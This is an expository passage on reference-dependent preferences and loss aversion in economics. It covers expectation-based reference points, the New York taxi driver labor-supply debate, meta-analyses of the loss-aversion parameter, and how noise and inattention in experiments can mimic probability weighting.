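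When prices are uncertain, the most Ann will pay depends on what she expected. Suppose she thought the shoes would be free with probability q and otherwise far too expensive, but finds them at a price in between. She will pay up to 40 + 20q dollars, which is $42 if q was 10% and $58 if it was 90%, because the more she counted on having the shoes, the more it hurts to leave without them. Now suppose she was sure of buying them at a low price. If she expected to get them free, she will pay up to $60, but if she expected to pay $30, she will pay up to $70, because only the amount above $30 feels like a loss. Her tastes are the same in all these examples, with the shoes worth $60 to her, but the correction to her maximum price ranges from −$18 to +$10.

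Expectations can even lead her to buy when she would be better off without the chance. If the shoes are equally likely to be free or to cost $30, her only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices. But if λ were above 7, the prospect of paying $30 when she might have paid nothing would be so unpleasant that she would be better off if the shop were closed. She can't plan to stay away, because she knows she would take the shoes if they were free.

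For decisions that people make well before they learn the outcome, Kőszegi and Rabin have another concept, choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, in which the reference point adjusts to whatever the person chooses. With η = 1, an even chance of winning x is then worth

0.5x − 0.25(λ − 1)x.

The second part is negative because a quarter of the time she gets nothing and compares it with x, a quarter of the time she gets x and compares it with nothing, and the loss weighs more than the gain. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) point out in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* that she would turn down a free lottery ticket if λ is above 3. So with η = 1, the λ of 3.5 that matches the 1992 estimate makes her violate dominance, the same kind of flaw economists had worked to remove from prospect theory.

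### The case for adding a parameter

Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, recommends building models this way in general. He wants economists to write what he calls portable extensions of existing models, in which one value of a parameter reproduces the old theory and other values introduce the new psychology. A researcher can then estimate the parameter and test whether it differs from the value that reproduces the old theory. She can also use the estimate in a new setting, since the old model already applies there. Kőszegi and Rabin hope for a recipe that turns any standard model into a reference-dependent one without further choices by the analyst.

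They concede that the recipe isn't complete. Someone has to decide when Ann first started thinking about the shoes, since expectations from before that moment don't count, and which goods she experiences as different. In their example, a person expected six ounces of one brand of premium orange juice and is offered eight ounces of another brand that she can barely tell from the first. If the brands count as separate goods, the model can make the silly prediction that she will refuse the trade to avoid losing the first brand.

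The method also makes it easy to read too much into an estimate. If the parameter differs from its "off" value, the old model fits worse than the new one. The reason could be the psychology that the new term is meant to capture, or something else the old model left out that is correlated with that term.

### One answer, four reference points

The analyst's most consequential choice in such a model is the reference point. Suppose we observe only that Ann will pay at most $60 for some shoes, and we assume η = 1 and λ = 2 as before. The value we infer she places on the shoes, and therefore the size of the correction, depends on the reference point we choose.

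| Assumed reference point | Implied value of the shoes | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo: no shoes, no money spent | $90 | −$30 |
| Expectation: she planned to buy at this price | $40 | +$20 |
| Expectation: she chose the best plan for a known price | $60 | $0 |
| Goal: get the shoes for $50 | $43.33 | +$16.67 |

In the first row, she values the shoes highly, but her reluctance to part with money holds her back. In the second, she overpays because she had already counted on having them. Her answer fits both explanations equally well.

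Goals may also serve as reference points, since they can differ from both what people have and what they expect. *Reference dependence*, a chapter of online course notes, gives an example in which Trish and Sally each do 35 sit-ups. Trish, who was aiming for 39, is disappointed, while Sally is pleased.

Much of the evidence for the status quo as the reference point came from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that participants in endowment experiments probably expected to keep what they had, so the evidence is equally consistent with expectations as the reference point. They also cite John List's finding that the effect is much weaker among experienced traders of sports cards, who presumably expect to part with their cards. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to change what people expect without changing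 what they own.

### Changing expectations in the laboratory

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, did this with a dull task, counting zeros in tables of digits. Participants could work for as long as they liked at a piece rate. They had an even chance of receiving what they had earned, and otherwise got a fixed payment, which was €3 for some and €7 for others. The size of the fixed payment doesn't affect what an extra table is worth, so the standard model predicts that it won't change how long people work. Participants worked longer when it was €7, as they would if they wanted to avoid earning less than the fixed payment they might have received.

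Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people an object and varied their chance of being allowed to trade it. People with a lower chance were more likely to choose to keep the object. Heffetz and List (2014) ran similar tests in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* but found little of the predicted effect, and several later experiments also had weak or contrary results.

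Campos-Mercade and colleagues suspect that the experimenters were averaging over people who respond in opposite directions. All the tests assumed that everyone is loss averse, but the theory predicts that gain-seeking people, who have a λ below 1, will react to a change in expectations in the opposite way to loss-averse people. The researchers therefore measured each person's λ before changing their expectations, in one experiment on work and another on trading.

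The work experiment had 500 participants at the University of California, San Diego, who transcribed lines of blurry Greek text. In the first stage, they said how many lines they would do at various piece rates, some fixed (such as 20 cents) and some uncertain with the same average (such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents). A loss-averse person does less work when the rate is uncertain, and a gain-seeking person does more. In the second stage, everyone had a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a line. In the low condition, they also had a 45% chance of receiving nothing and a 5% chance of receiving $20. In the high condition, those two chances were swapped.

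For a standard worker, an extra line is worth 10 cents in both conditions, half of 20 cents. In the model it is worth

10 cents × [1 ± 0.4(λ − 1)],

with a minus in the low condition and a plus in the high one. A person with λ = 2 acts as if a line were worth 6 cents in the low condition and 14 cents in the high one. With λ = 0.5, the figures are 12 and 8 cents, so she should work less in the high condition.

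Of the 453 people with usable answers, 71% were estimated to be loss averse and 29% gain-seeking, with a median λ of 1.66. For half of them, though, the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether λ was above or below 1, and only 11% were significantly gain-seeking. Effort was about 26% higher on average in the high condition. The increase was larger for people with a higher λ, but the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking people also worked slightly more on average in the high condition, although the model predicts they would work less.

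In the trading experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn each received one of two objects and said how much they liked and wanted each, and which they would choose. The researchers inferred λ from how strongly each person favoured the object she had been given. Each person then received one of two new objects and could keep it or trade it. In the high condition, there was a 50% chance that she would have to trade regardless of her choice. A loss-averse person should then be more willing to trade, because she dislikes being uncertain about which object she will get, and trying to keep hers creates that uncertainty.

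The effect of the high condition depended on participants' loss aversion, λ. Its fitted effect on the share who chose to trade was −0.34 + 0.22λ, which is a fall of 23 percentage points at λ = 0.5 and a rise of 21 points at λ = 2.5. The averages hid this pattern, since 38% chose to trade in both conditions, which on its own looks like a failure for the theory. About a quarter of the participants (24%) were gain-seeking. If only the status quo mattered, the risk of a forced trade should have affected neither the gain-seeking participants nor the loss-averse ones.

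This is good evidence that expectations matter, since λ was measured with one pair of objects and predicted behaviour with another. It is weaker evidence for the particular model. The model predicts that the effect changes sign at λ = 1, but in the fitted line it does so at about 1.5. Noise in the measured λ can't explain this by itself, because noise doesn't change how many people trade on average, and a mostly loss-averse group should have traded more. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that gain-seeking people may react more strongly than loss-averse ones, or that other influences, such as the status quo and attention, also matter. People who were more loss-averse also traded less in the low condition, where the choice-acclimating version of the model predicts no relationship between loss aversion and trading. Even with λ included, the regression explained only 2% of the variation in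 who traded.

Estimates of λ also don't seem to carry over from one setting to another, which is a problem for Rabin's hope of portable parameters. Participants in the work experiment also chose between lotteries. The λ estimated from their lottery choices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the λ from their work choices, and it didn't predict how they responded to the change in expectations.

### New York taxi drivers

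The longest dispute over reference points outside the laboratory concerns New York taxi drivers. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, explains why they make a good test. A driver typically leases a cab for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, keeps the fares, and decides when to stop. A driver with ordinary utility would work longer on days when fares are plentiful and less on slow days, while a driver with a daily income target would do the opposite.

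*Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) compared hours with average hourly earnings in three sets of handwritten trip sheets, covering 70, 1,044 and 712 shifts. The simplest estimates of the elasticity of hours ranged from −0.62 to −0.19. An elasticity of −0.5 would mean that a driver works about 5% less when hourly earnings are 10% higher. But errors in recording hours create a negative relationship even if there is none, because hourly earnings are income divided by hours. The researchers therefore used the earnings of other drivers on the same day to predict each driver's wage. In the two larger samples, the elasticity was then between −1.31 and −0.93, a range that includes the −1 that a fixed income target would produce.

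Farber writes down a simple model with a gain-loss term that shows when to expect this. A driver who earns Y in h hours, with a target T, has utility

(1 ± α)(Y − T) − θh^(1+ν)/(1+ν),

with a plus below the target and a minus above it. The parameter α is the strength of the gain-loss term, and α = 0 gives back the standard worker. The last part is the unpleasantness of working. Take ν = 1 and α = 1/3, so that a dollar below the target matters twice as much as a dollar above it. Let the driver expect $30 an hour, and choose θ so that she then works nine hours. Her target is $270.

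| Actual hourly wage | Hours without a target | Hours with a target | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6.0 | 8.0 | +2.0 |
| $27 | 8.1 | 10.0 | +1.9 |
| $30 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| $36 | 10.8 | 7.5 | −3.3 |
| $40 | 12.0 | 8.0 | −4.0 |

At any wage between about $26 and $37, she stops at exactly $270, so a higher wage means fewer hours. Outside this range she no longer aims for the target, and her hours rise with the wage. If she had known about the $36 in advance, her target would have been about $389 and she would have worked 10.8 hours, the same as without a target. Kőszegi and Rabin make this distinction for taxi drivers. Unexpectedly high wages in the morning can lead them to go home early, but high wages that they expected should not.

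Farber had earlier questioned the use of daily averages, since wages vary a lot within a day. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he looked at each driver's decision to stop or continue after every trip. Drivers were clearly more likely to stop after long hours, but he couldn't detect an effect of income. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he estimated the targets directly. He found that a driver's target varied substantially from day to day and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it, so he doubted that targets were of much use.

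Crawford and Meng, in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, replied using the same data. Following Kőszegi and Rabin, they gave each driver a target for hours as well as income, and used her past averages to approximate her expectations. The theory then lets targets vary, because a driver expects different earnings on different days. They argue that having two targets reconciles Farber's result that stopping depends on hours and not income with the negative elasticities reported in 1997.

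Farber's 2014 study used electronic records of every trip in the city's yellow cabs from 2009 to 2013. In a sample of about five million shifts by 8,802 drivers, he too used other drivers' earnings to predict the wage. He estimated an elasticity of +0.59, which clearly favours the standard model. He also found that only about an eighth of the variation in average hourly earnings was unanticipated. If reference points are expectations, gain-loss utility can affect only the response to this eighth, so it can't explain much about when taxis are on the road, whatever the value of λ.

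But the bigger data still showed some signs of targets. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) re-examined when drivers stop work, using over 170 million trips from 2013. They let the effect of income vary over the shift and let each driver have her own stopping pattern. After 8.5 hours of work, a driver has about a 13% chance of ending her shift. If she has earned 10% more by then (about $26), this chance rises by 3%, or 0.4 percentage points.

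The effect depends strongly on when the driver earns the money. An extra $26 earned in the eighth hour raises the chance of stopping by about 10%, but the same amount earned in the first four hours has little or no effect. A fixed daily target can't explain this, since a dollar brings the driver equally close to it at any hour. Thakral and Tô propose that the reference point adjusts to surprises gradually. They estimate that it adjusts by about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four hours, and that losses weigh about 2.6 times as much as gains. The 2.6 is their estimate of 1 + η(λ − 1), because η and λ can't be separately estimated from drivers' choices.

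This model fits the timing well, but the estimated effect of income depends heavily on the controls. The 3% estimate would be close to zero with controls only for hours worked, and about 8% with controls for the driver and the time as well, but not for location. The latest objection centres on location.

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, explain the same pattern without a reference point. A long trip from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx pays well but leaves the driver where passengers are scarce. Her prospects for the next hour are poor, so it makes sense to go home. They estimated a model of forward-looking drivers on nearly 28 million trips from 2012. Data simulated from the model showed both the negative elasticities reported in 1997 and the stronger effect of recent earnings. They trace the negative elasticities to drivers taking more breaks as a shift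 goes on, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts.

Thakral and Tô had considered whether high earnings might signal poor prospects, and found the reverse. After they adjusted for time and weather, a good hour tended to precede another good hour. Both findings could be true, since a busy hour for the city is different from a single long ride out of Manhattan. Thakral and Tô also controlled for the neighbourhood where each trip ended. When they used only the variation in earnings that came from the speed of nearby traffic, recent earnings still had a strong effect, though the estimate was less precise. So Buchholz and colleagues have shown that drivers without targets could produce the pattern, which makes it much weaker evidence for targets, but they haven't shown that drivers have no targets.

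### Bunching at a visible target

Taxi drivers' behaviour is hard to interpret partly because researchers can't observe their income targets. In Farber's model, a driver with a $270 target earns exactly $270 in a shift over a wide range of wages. If we knew the target, we could look for a cluster of shifts ending at that amount, which economists call bunching.

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined almost ten million marathon finishing times and found that they bunched at round numbers such as four hours, which are obvious targets for runners. The bunching came partly from how runners planned the race and partly from changes in effort near the finish. Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon and official pacesetters couldn't account for it.

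Round numbers have no special place in a standard model of effort, so bunching at them is persuasive evidence that runners use them as reference points. It is less informative about loss aversion. Runners will bunch at four hours if each minute over hurts more than each minute under pleases. But they will also bunch if they weigh all minutes equally and enjoy being able to say that they broke four hours, by any margin. The amount of bunching also depends on how hard it is to speed up after 40 kilometres, so we can't estimate λ from it without knowing that too.

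## Measuring the size of the correction

Most estimates of λ and the other parameters come from experiments in which a researcher picks the lotteries and people say what they would choose or pay. The estimates depend on how the researcher asks the question.

### Ways of asking

The simplest procedure is a binary choice, such as Ann's ticket (a 10% chance of $25) or a sure $3. People understand the question and don't have to think of a number. But the researcher learns little from one answer. If Ann takes the ticket, she probably values it at $3 or more, and she might answer differently tomorrow. Bisection reduces the number of questions by halving the remaining range each time. If the range starts at $0 to $25, five answers narrow it to a width of 78 cents. If she makes an early mistake, though, the remaining questions cover the wrong range.

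In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) use a computer program that updates its estimate of a person's parameters after each choice, allowing for the possibility that the person chose by mistake, and uses the new estimate to select the next question.

A price list puts many binary choices on one page. Ann might choose between the ticket and each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $10. If she takes the ticket up to $3 and the money from $4, her certainty equivalent is between $3 and $4. Tversky and Kahneman used such lists in 1992. Lists are quick, but people don't always choose the same option in a list as they would if the choice appeared alone. In 2019, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found a significant difference between the two formats when people chose between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. The difference was not significant when both options were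 risky (a 50% chance of $3 or a 40% chance of $4).

A researcher can also ask Ann for her certainty equivalent directly. Researchers often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism to reward honest answers. Ann names the lowest price at which she would sell the ticket, and a random draw sets an offer. She sells at the offered price if it is at least as high as hers, and otherwise she keeps the ticket. If the ticket is worth $4 to her but she asks for $5, an offer of $4.50 leaves her with the ticket when she would rather have had the money. One question yields an exact number, but people tend to ask for more as sellers than their choices imply, as Tversky and Kahneman suspected of the students in Beijing.

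With all these procedures, researchers usually assume formulas to separate the value function from the probability weights. The tradeoff method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced in 1996, needs no formula for either. Suppose Ann compares two bets on the same coin. The first pays $20 on heads and $10 on tails, and the second pays x on heads and nothing on tails. She says that they are equally good when x is $38. The researcher then replaces the $20 with $38 and asks again, and this time Ann answers $57. Writing w for the weight she gives to heads, prospect theory implies

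w·[v(38) − v(20)] = (1 − w)·[v(10) − v(0)]

w·[v(57) − v(38)] = (1 − w)·[v(10) − v(0)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from $20 to $38 is worth as much to her as the step from $38 to $57, whatever w is. The second step is a dollar larger, so her value function is slightly concave.

The researcher can now measure a probability weight as well, by finding the probability p at which Ann values a sure $38 as much as a gamble that pays $57 with probability p and $20 otherwise. Since $38 is halfway between $20 and $57 in value to Ann, the decision weight w(p) must be 0.5. If Ann's answer is 65%, then she gives a 65% chance a decision weight of 0.5.

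The method's weakness is that each question uses the previous answer. If Ann carelessly says $42 instead of $38, her next answer will be about $61 instead of $57. The steps are then $22 and $19, so her value function looks convex.

### From four answers to four parameters

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates of prospect theory's value and weighting functions from 166 papers. About 32% came from binary choices, 31% from lists, 21% from stated values and 14% from bisection. In 82% of cases, the original researchers assumed a power function for value, v(x) = x^r.

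A common formula for the weights is

w(p)/[1 − w(p)] = δ·[p/(1 − p)]^γ.

Here γ is likelihood sensitivity, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. With these formulas, four answers are enough to estimate r, γ, δ and λ.

| Lottery | Ann's answer | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | Worth $36 | w(0.5) = 0.36^r |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | Worth $74 | 0.74^r = w(0.5) + [1 − w(0.5)]·0.5^r |
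| 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | Worth $8 | w(0.1) = 0.08^r |
| Even chance of losing $50 or winning x | Acceptable if x is at least $100 | λ = (100/50)^r |

Solving the first two rows for their two unknowns gives r ≈ 0.66 and w(0.5) ≈ 0.51. Economists often report 1 − r, here 0.34, as the curvature, so that zero means a straight line. The third row then gives w(0.1) ≈ 0.19, and the two weights together imply γ ≈ 0.68 and δ ≈ 1.04. If Ann's curvature and her weight on an even chance are the same for losses as for gains, the last row gives λ ≈ 1.58. A researcher who assumed a straight-line value function would get λ = 2 from the same answer.

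With four parameters, the formulas can match these four answers exactly, so the fit doesn't show that the formulas are right. A small change in one answer can also change the estimates substantially. If Ann had said $76 instead of $74 in the second row, her curvature would be 0.43, her likelihood sensitivity 0.64 and her λ 1.49. Researchers therefore ask many more questions and find the parameters that best fit all the answers, which requires a further assumption about decision noise.

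### Repeating the 1979 problems

Before measuring the correction, we can check whether people still make the choices that led Kahneman and Tversky to propose it. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with amounts converted into current local currency. The pooled results matched the originals for 16 problems. In 15 of these, a significant majority chose the same option as in 1979, and in the remaining one, neither study found a clear majority.

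Kahneman and Tversky's argument rested on comparisons between problems, and 12 of 13 comparisons also replicated. The exception involved a choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. In the original study, the majority preference reversed when the gains became losses. This time people split 51 to 49 in both versions, so there was no clear preference to reverse. Reversals between gains and losses were the least reliable result overall, appearing in 73% of the tests within single countries. All the other comparisons held in every country.

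Ruggeri and colleagues found that 77% of the effects they measured in individual countries were weaker than in the original 1979 study. They also report that prospect theory accounts for 91% of the choice patterns and expected utility for 44%. This comparison is biased towards prospect theory, which contains expected utility as a special case and so accounts for every pattern that expected utility does. Their replication is good evidence for the direction of the correction, but it doesn't estimate λ or any other parameter.

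### How large is loss aversion?

*Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 papers. The average is 1.955, somewhat below the 1992 estimate of 2.25, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.82 and 2.10. Most of the studies were experiments, but others used stock prices, transport surveys and television game shows.

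The estimate depends on whether researchers report the mean or the median λ of their participants. In 85 cases they reported both for the same people. The means average 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a minority of very high values pulls up the mean. Selective publication may also inflate the estimates. Those in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, although the difference was not statistically significant.

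*A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) found an average λ of only 1.31. At that value, someone with a straight-line value function and equal weights on both sides of a coin toss would need a possible gain of $131 to accept a possible loss of $100. With a λ of 1.955, they would need about $196.

Brown and colleagues point to several differences that could explain the gap. They used estimates as originally reported, with various formulas and definitions of λ. Walasek and colleagues instead fitted one model to all the raw data, with the same curvature for gains and losses. This limited them to published experiments that had available data and used lotteries with both gains and losses, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They also excluded studies that based each question on earlier answers, as the tradeoff method does, because such questions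 might distort their fitting procedure.

Refitting makes the estimates more comparable, but the sample is small and may be unusual. The larger collection is more representative of the literature, including its inconsistent methods. In a third meta-analysis, Neumann and Böckenholt averaged 109 estimates from consumers' brand choices and got 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies. All three averages are above 1, but we shouldn't treat any of them as a constant of human nature. The study features that Brown and colleagues recorded explained only 14% of the variation between estimates.

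### Is loss aversion general?

Chapman and colleagues offered a representative sample of 1,000 people in the US a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, but 60% accepted it. Among 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh, only 28% did. Eighty-seven experts had predicted that about 30% of each group would accept. The representative sample differs even more from the Rotterdam students, 88% of whom refused a bet with slightly better than fair odds.

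This one choice can't separate λ from curvature, so the researchers also estimated each person's parameters from a series of adaptive questions. In three measurements on representative samples, 57%, 47% and 55% of people were loss tolerant (λ below 1). Among comparable students, the figures were 32%, 22% and 16%. The estimates started from the assumption that people are considerably loss averse, so the high rates of loss tolerance were not built into the method.

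Participants' tolerance of losses does not appear to come from carelessness with the researchers' money. A model based on their limited liability fitted the choices very poorly, and the same people were cautious when they had nothing to lose. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in stocks, which suggests that the measure reflects behaviour outside the survey.

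Chapman and colleagues think earlier studies missed this mainly because they mostly recruited students. Some studies also left out the bets that would have revealed it. For example, von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated a median λ of 2.38 for a general population, but none of their 56 lotteries had a negative expected value. Without such bets, researchers can't measure how loss-tolerant a loss-tolerant person is.

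In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed that the range of bets can change the estimate of λ. Suppose the gains in an experiment run up to $40 but the losses only up to $20. A $10 loss is then in the middle of the losses, while a $10 gain is near the bottom of the gains, so the loss may feel larger by comparison. By varying the two ranges, Walasek and Stewart obtained loss aversion, equal weighting and even the reverse of loss aversion. But changing the ranges also changes the lotteries from which λ is estimated. If the fitted formula is slightly wrong, the estimate could shift even though people treat any given lottery in the same way.

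Ert and Erev's *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* lists six features of experiments that make loss-averse choices more likely. These include presenting the safe option as the status quo, using high stakes or large nominal amounts, and mixing in very attractive gambles that make the others look worse.

Some sceptics conclude that there is no general principle of loss aversion. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that loss aversion appears in some environments and not in others. Eldad Yechiam re-examined the early evidence and argued that people often don't overweight small losses, only very large ones. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, adds that inertia could explain much of the evidence from outside gambling. A person who doesn't dread losing a mug may still keep it because trading it isn't worth the bother.

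Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 that loss aversion varies in strength but is real, and they found it even with small amounts of money. Critics answered that their methods favoured loss aversion. Both sides still accept that the size of the effect depends on the setting. The evidence supports an average λ above 1 in most experiments with students, but not a λ of 2 for everyone. In the US population, about half of people may have a λ below 1.

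### Curvature and likelihood sensitivity

For the rest of the correction, Imai and colleagues estimate an average curvature of 0.33 for gains, compared with 0.12 in the 1992 study, and an average likelihood sensitivity of 0.68. They estimate a 99% probability that a future study will find sensitivity below 1, but they are much less certain about its exact value.

Putting these averages straight into the formula is risky, because parameters averaged across studies need not reproduce the behaviour of people in any one of them. With their average δ of 0.98, a 10% chance of $25 is worth about $1.94, or 56 cents less than its expected value. With the 1992 parameters it was worth $3.70, more than its expected value, so the correction has changed sign. The weight on a 10% chance is almost the same in both cases (0.180 and 0.186), and most of the difference comes from the curvature of the value function.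 With the pooled averages, a person would be risk averse about any single gain, however unlikely, whereas the 1992 students were clearly risk seeking when a gain was unlikely.

The elicitation method was the best predictor of an estimate. Compared with binary choices, price lists for certainty equivalents gave curvature about 0.25 lower and likelihood sensitivity about 0.17 lower. Bisection lowered both by about 0.09, while stated values gave slightly lower curvature and about the same sensitivity. If we subtract the price-list differences from the pooled averages, the ticket is worth $5.35 instead of $1.94.

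These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than the method could explain the differences. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Bouchouicha and colleagues that presented identical choices in both formats and supports a causal effect. The method is the best predictor among the recorded features of the studies, but all the features together explain only about half of the variation in curvature and a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The method accounts for a little over a third of the explained variation in each.

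### Choices and valuations

Prospect theory implicitly assumes procedure invariance, meaning that measured preferences don't depend on how a researcher elicits them. Psychologists had doubted this since 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported preference reversals. In a typical experiment, people choose between two bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, and also put a price on each. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some researchers concluded that people construct their preferences as they answer, instead of having stable ones.

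*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose 100 people all value an even chance of $30 at exactly $12. When they choose between this lottery and a sure $14, they act as if its value were $12 plus a random error with a standard deviation of $4. When they state a value, the error has a standard deviation of $2. About 69 of them will choose the $14, but about 84 will state a value below $14. If they all valued the lottery at $16 instead, about 31 would choose the $14 and about 16 would state a value below it. People look more cautious in valuations in the first case and more cautious in choices in the second, though their preferences don't change between the two tasks.

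Two unequal percentages don't establish that preferences have changed. In this example, stable preferences require only that both percentages fall on the same side of 50. The same holds when people have different true values, provided those values are spread symmetrically and are unrelated to the noise. If we assume only that each person's noise is symmetric, the two percentages can be up to 50 points apart even when preferences are stable.

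O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

| Result | 323 earlier experiments | 424 recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Choices favour the safer option more than valuations do | 72% | 80% |
| The two percentages differ significantly | 67% | 55% |
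| They are significantly on opposite sides of 50 | 20% | 12% |
| They are significantly more than 50 points apart | 3% | 0% |

Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with stable preferences. But these tests allow so many combinations of percentages that they would miss many real changes, so passing them is only weak evidence of stability.

The recent studies allow a stricter test because they record both what each person chose and how she valued the same lottery. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that tastes and noise follow normal distributions and compared the average preference in choices with that in valuations for 84 sets of experiments. They rejected equality in 77% or 82% of the sets, depending on the estimation method. The differences had no consistent direction overall. People were usually more risk averse in choices when they compared a sure amount with a lottery with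 two outcomes, but more risk averse in valuations when the lottery had three.

Choices were also about twice as variable as valuations. If preferences are stable, valuations therefore measure them more precisely. O'Donoghue and colleagues still recommend collecting both, since a researcher with only one kind of answer can't tell whether the two conflict. Their tests that reject stability depend on the distributions they assume, and the stated values were lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the average. Some of the apparent instability could therefore come from assuming the wrong distribution for tastes or noise.

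## When the data cannot separate preference, correction and noise

Collecting more answers narrows the margin of error around an estimate, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same answers. Economists call this a problem of identification. The data identify a parameter if unlimited answers of the same kind would fix its value. Many common experiments don't produce data that can do this, because noise and loss aversion can each look like probability weighting.

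### Random answers that look like probability weighting

Suppose everyone values lotteries at their expected value, except that 12% of people answer carelessly and are equally likely to name any amount between $0 and $25. For a 10% chance of $25, the careful people say $2.50 and the careless ones average $12.50. The mean answer is

0.88 × $2.50 + 0.12 × $12.50 = $3.70,

which is also what prospect theory gives with the 1992 parameters. Yet nobody in this group overweights small probabilities.

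If a share ε of people answer at random, the mean answer for a chance p of $25 is

$25 × [p + ε(½ − p)].

This is the made-up rule k × (½ − p) × the prize again, with k equal to the share of careless people. The mean rises by only 88 cents for each extra dollar of expected value, so a researcher fitting a weighting function would find likelihood sensitivity below 1. The signs flip for losses, so the averages even show the fourfold pattern.

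A second question, about a 90% chance of $25, can distinguish the two explanations. The careless 12% would lower the mean answer from $22.50 to $21.30, but prospect theory predicts $16.99. Random answers shift the mean by the same amount at both ends of the probability scale, and 55% of people would have to be careless to bring it down to $16.99.

But this test assumes that the careful people are risk neutral. If they have the utility function x^0.373 and 29.3% of the group is careless, the mean answers match prospect theory at both 10% and 90%. Telling the explanations apart then requires a third question.

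| Chance of $25 | Prospect theory (1992) | Expected value, 12% careless | Utility x^0.373, 29.3% careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.70 | $3.70 | $3.70 |
| 50% | $9.34 | $12.50 | $6.42 |
| 90% | $16.99 | $21.30 | $16.99 |

Researchers can also look at the median, which is still $2.50 in the example with 12% careless people. A careless minority therefore can't explain why the median student in 1992 valued a 10% chance of $50 at $9. Asking each person twice also helps, since a careless person's two answers will be unrelated. Errors that everybody makes are harder to rule out. Someone who values the ticket at $2.50 can answer at most $2.50 too low but up to $22.50 too high, so even careful people's mistakes may raise the average.

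### Inattention in choices

When people choose between lotteries instead of naming values, carelessness pulls the results towards an even split. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, write the chance that a person chooses the riskier lottery as

E × (chance that she prefers it) + (1 − E) × ½,

where E is the probability that she pays enough attention to choose what she prefers.

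Suppose a person would take the riskier lottery in 2 questions out of 10 if she always paid attention. If she pays attention with probability 0.7 and otherwise chooses at random, she takes it in 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 questions on average and looks less risk averse than she is. Someone who would take it in 8 questions takes it in 7.1 on average and looks more risk averse than he is. The direction of the bias depends on the person and the set of questions. Repeating the questions doesn't remove the bias, because she will be inattentive again.

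Belzil and Jagelka estimated E for 1,224 Canadian high school seniors, who each made 55 choices between lotteries for real money. Some choices came in simple price lists, where one lottery became steadily more attractive and the first and last questions were easy. The rest came in harder lists without these features. Ignoring inattention biased the estimate of risk aversion by about 50% for the median student on the harder lists, but made little difference on the simple ones.

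To separate inattention from taste, they assumed that students pay more attention when the two lotteries differ more in expected payoff, and that attention also depends on how hard the list is and how many questions came before. If these things affect attention but not taste, the pattern of inconsistent choices reveals E. They also assumed that an inattentive student is equally likely to pick either lottery.

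Some outside evidence supports this interpretation. Students with a higher estimated tendency to make an effort also did better on an international test of adult literacy and were less erratic in a separate set of lottery choices. Test scores reflect ability as well as effort, though, so this doesn't show that E measures attention alone. A more direct check is to include questions in which one option is plainly worse, because no degree of risk aversion explains choosing it.

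### The common ratio effect without a preference for certainty

Noise can also produce one of the main patterns that prospect theory was meant to explain. Take the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and let D be the difference in expected utility:

D = u(3,000) − 0.80·u(4,000).

Dividing both chances by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. With u(0) = 0, the difference in expected utility is now D/4. If people add a random error of the same typical size to both comparisons, their second choice will be closer to 50–50.

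Suppose everyone has the same positive D and the errors follow a normal distribution. If 80% take the safer option in the first choice, 58% will take it in the second. The share falls, as in the common ratio effect, even though everyone's preferences satisfy independence.

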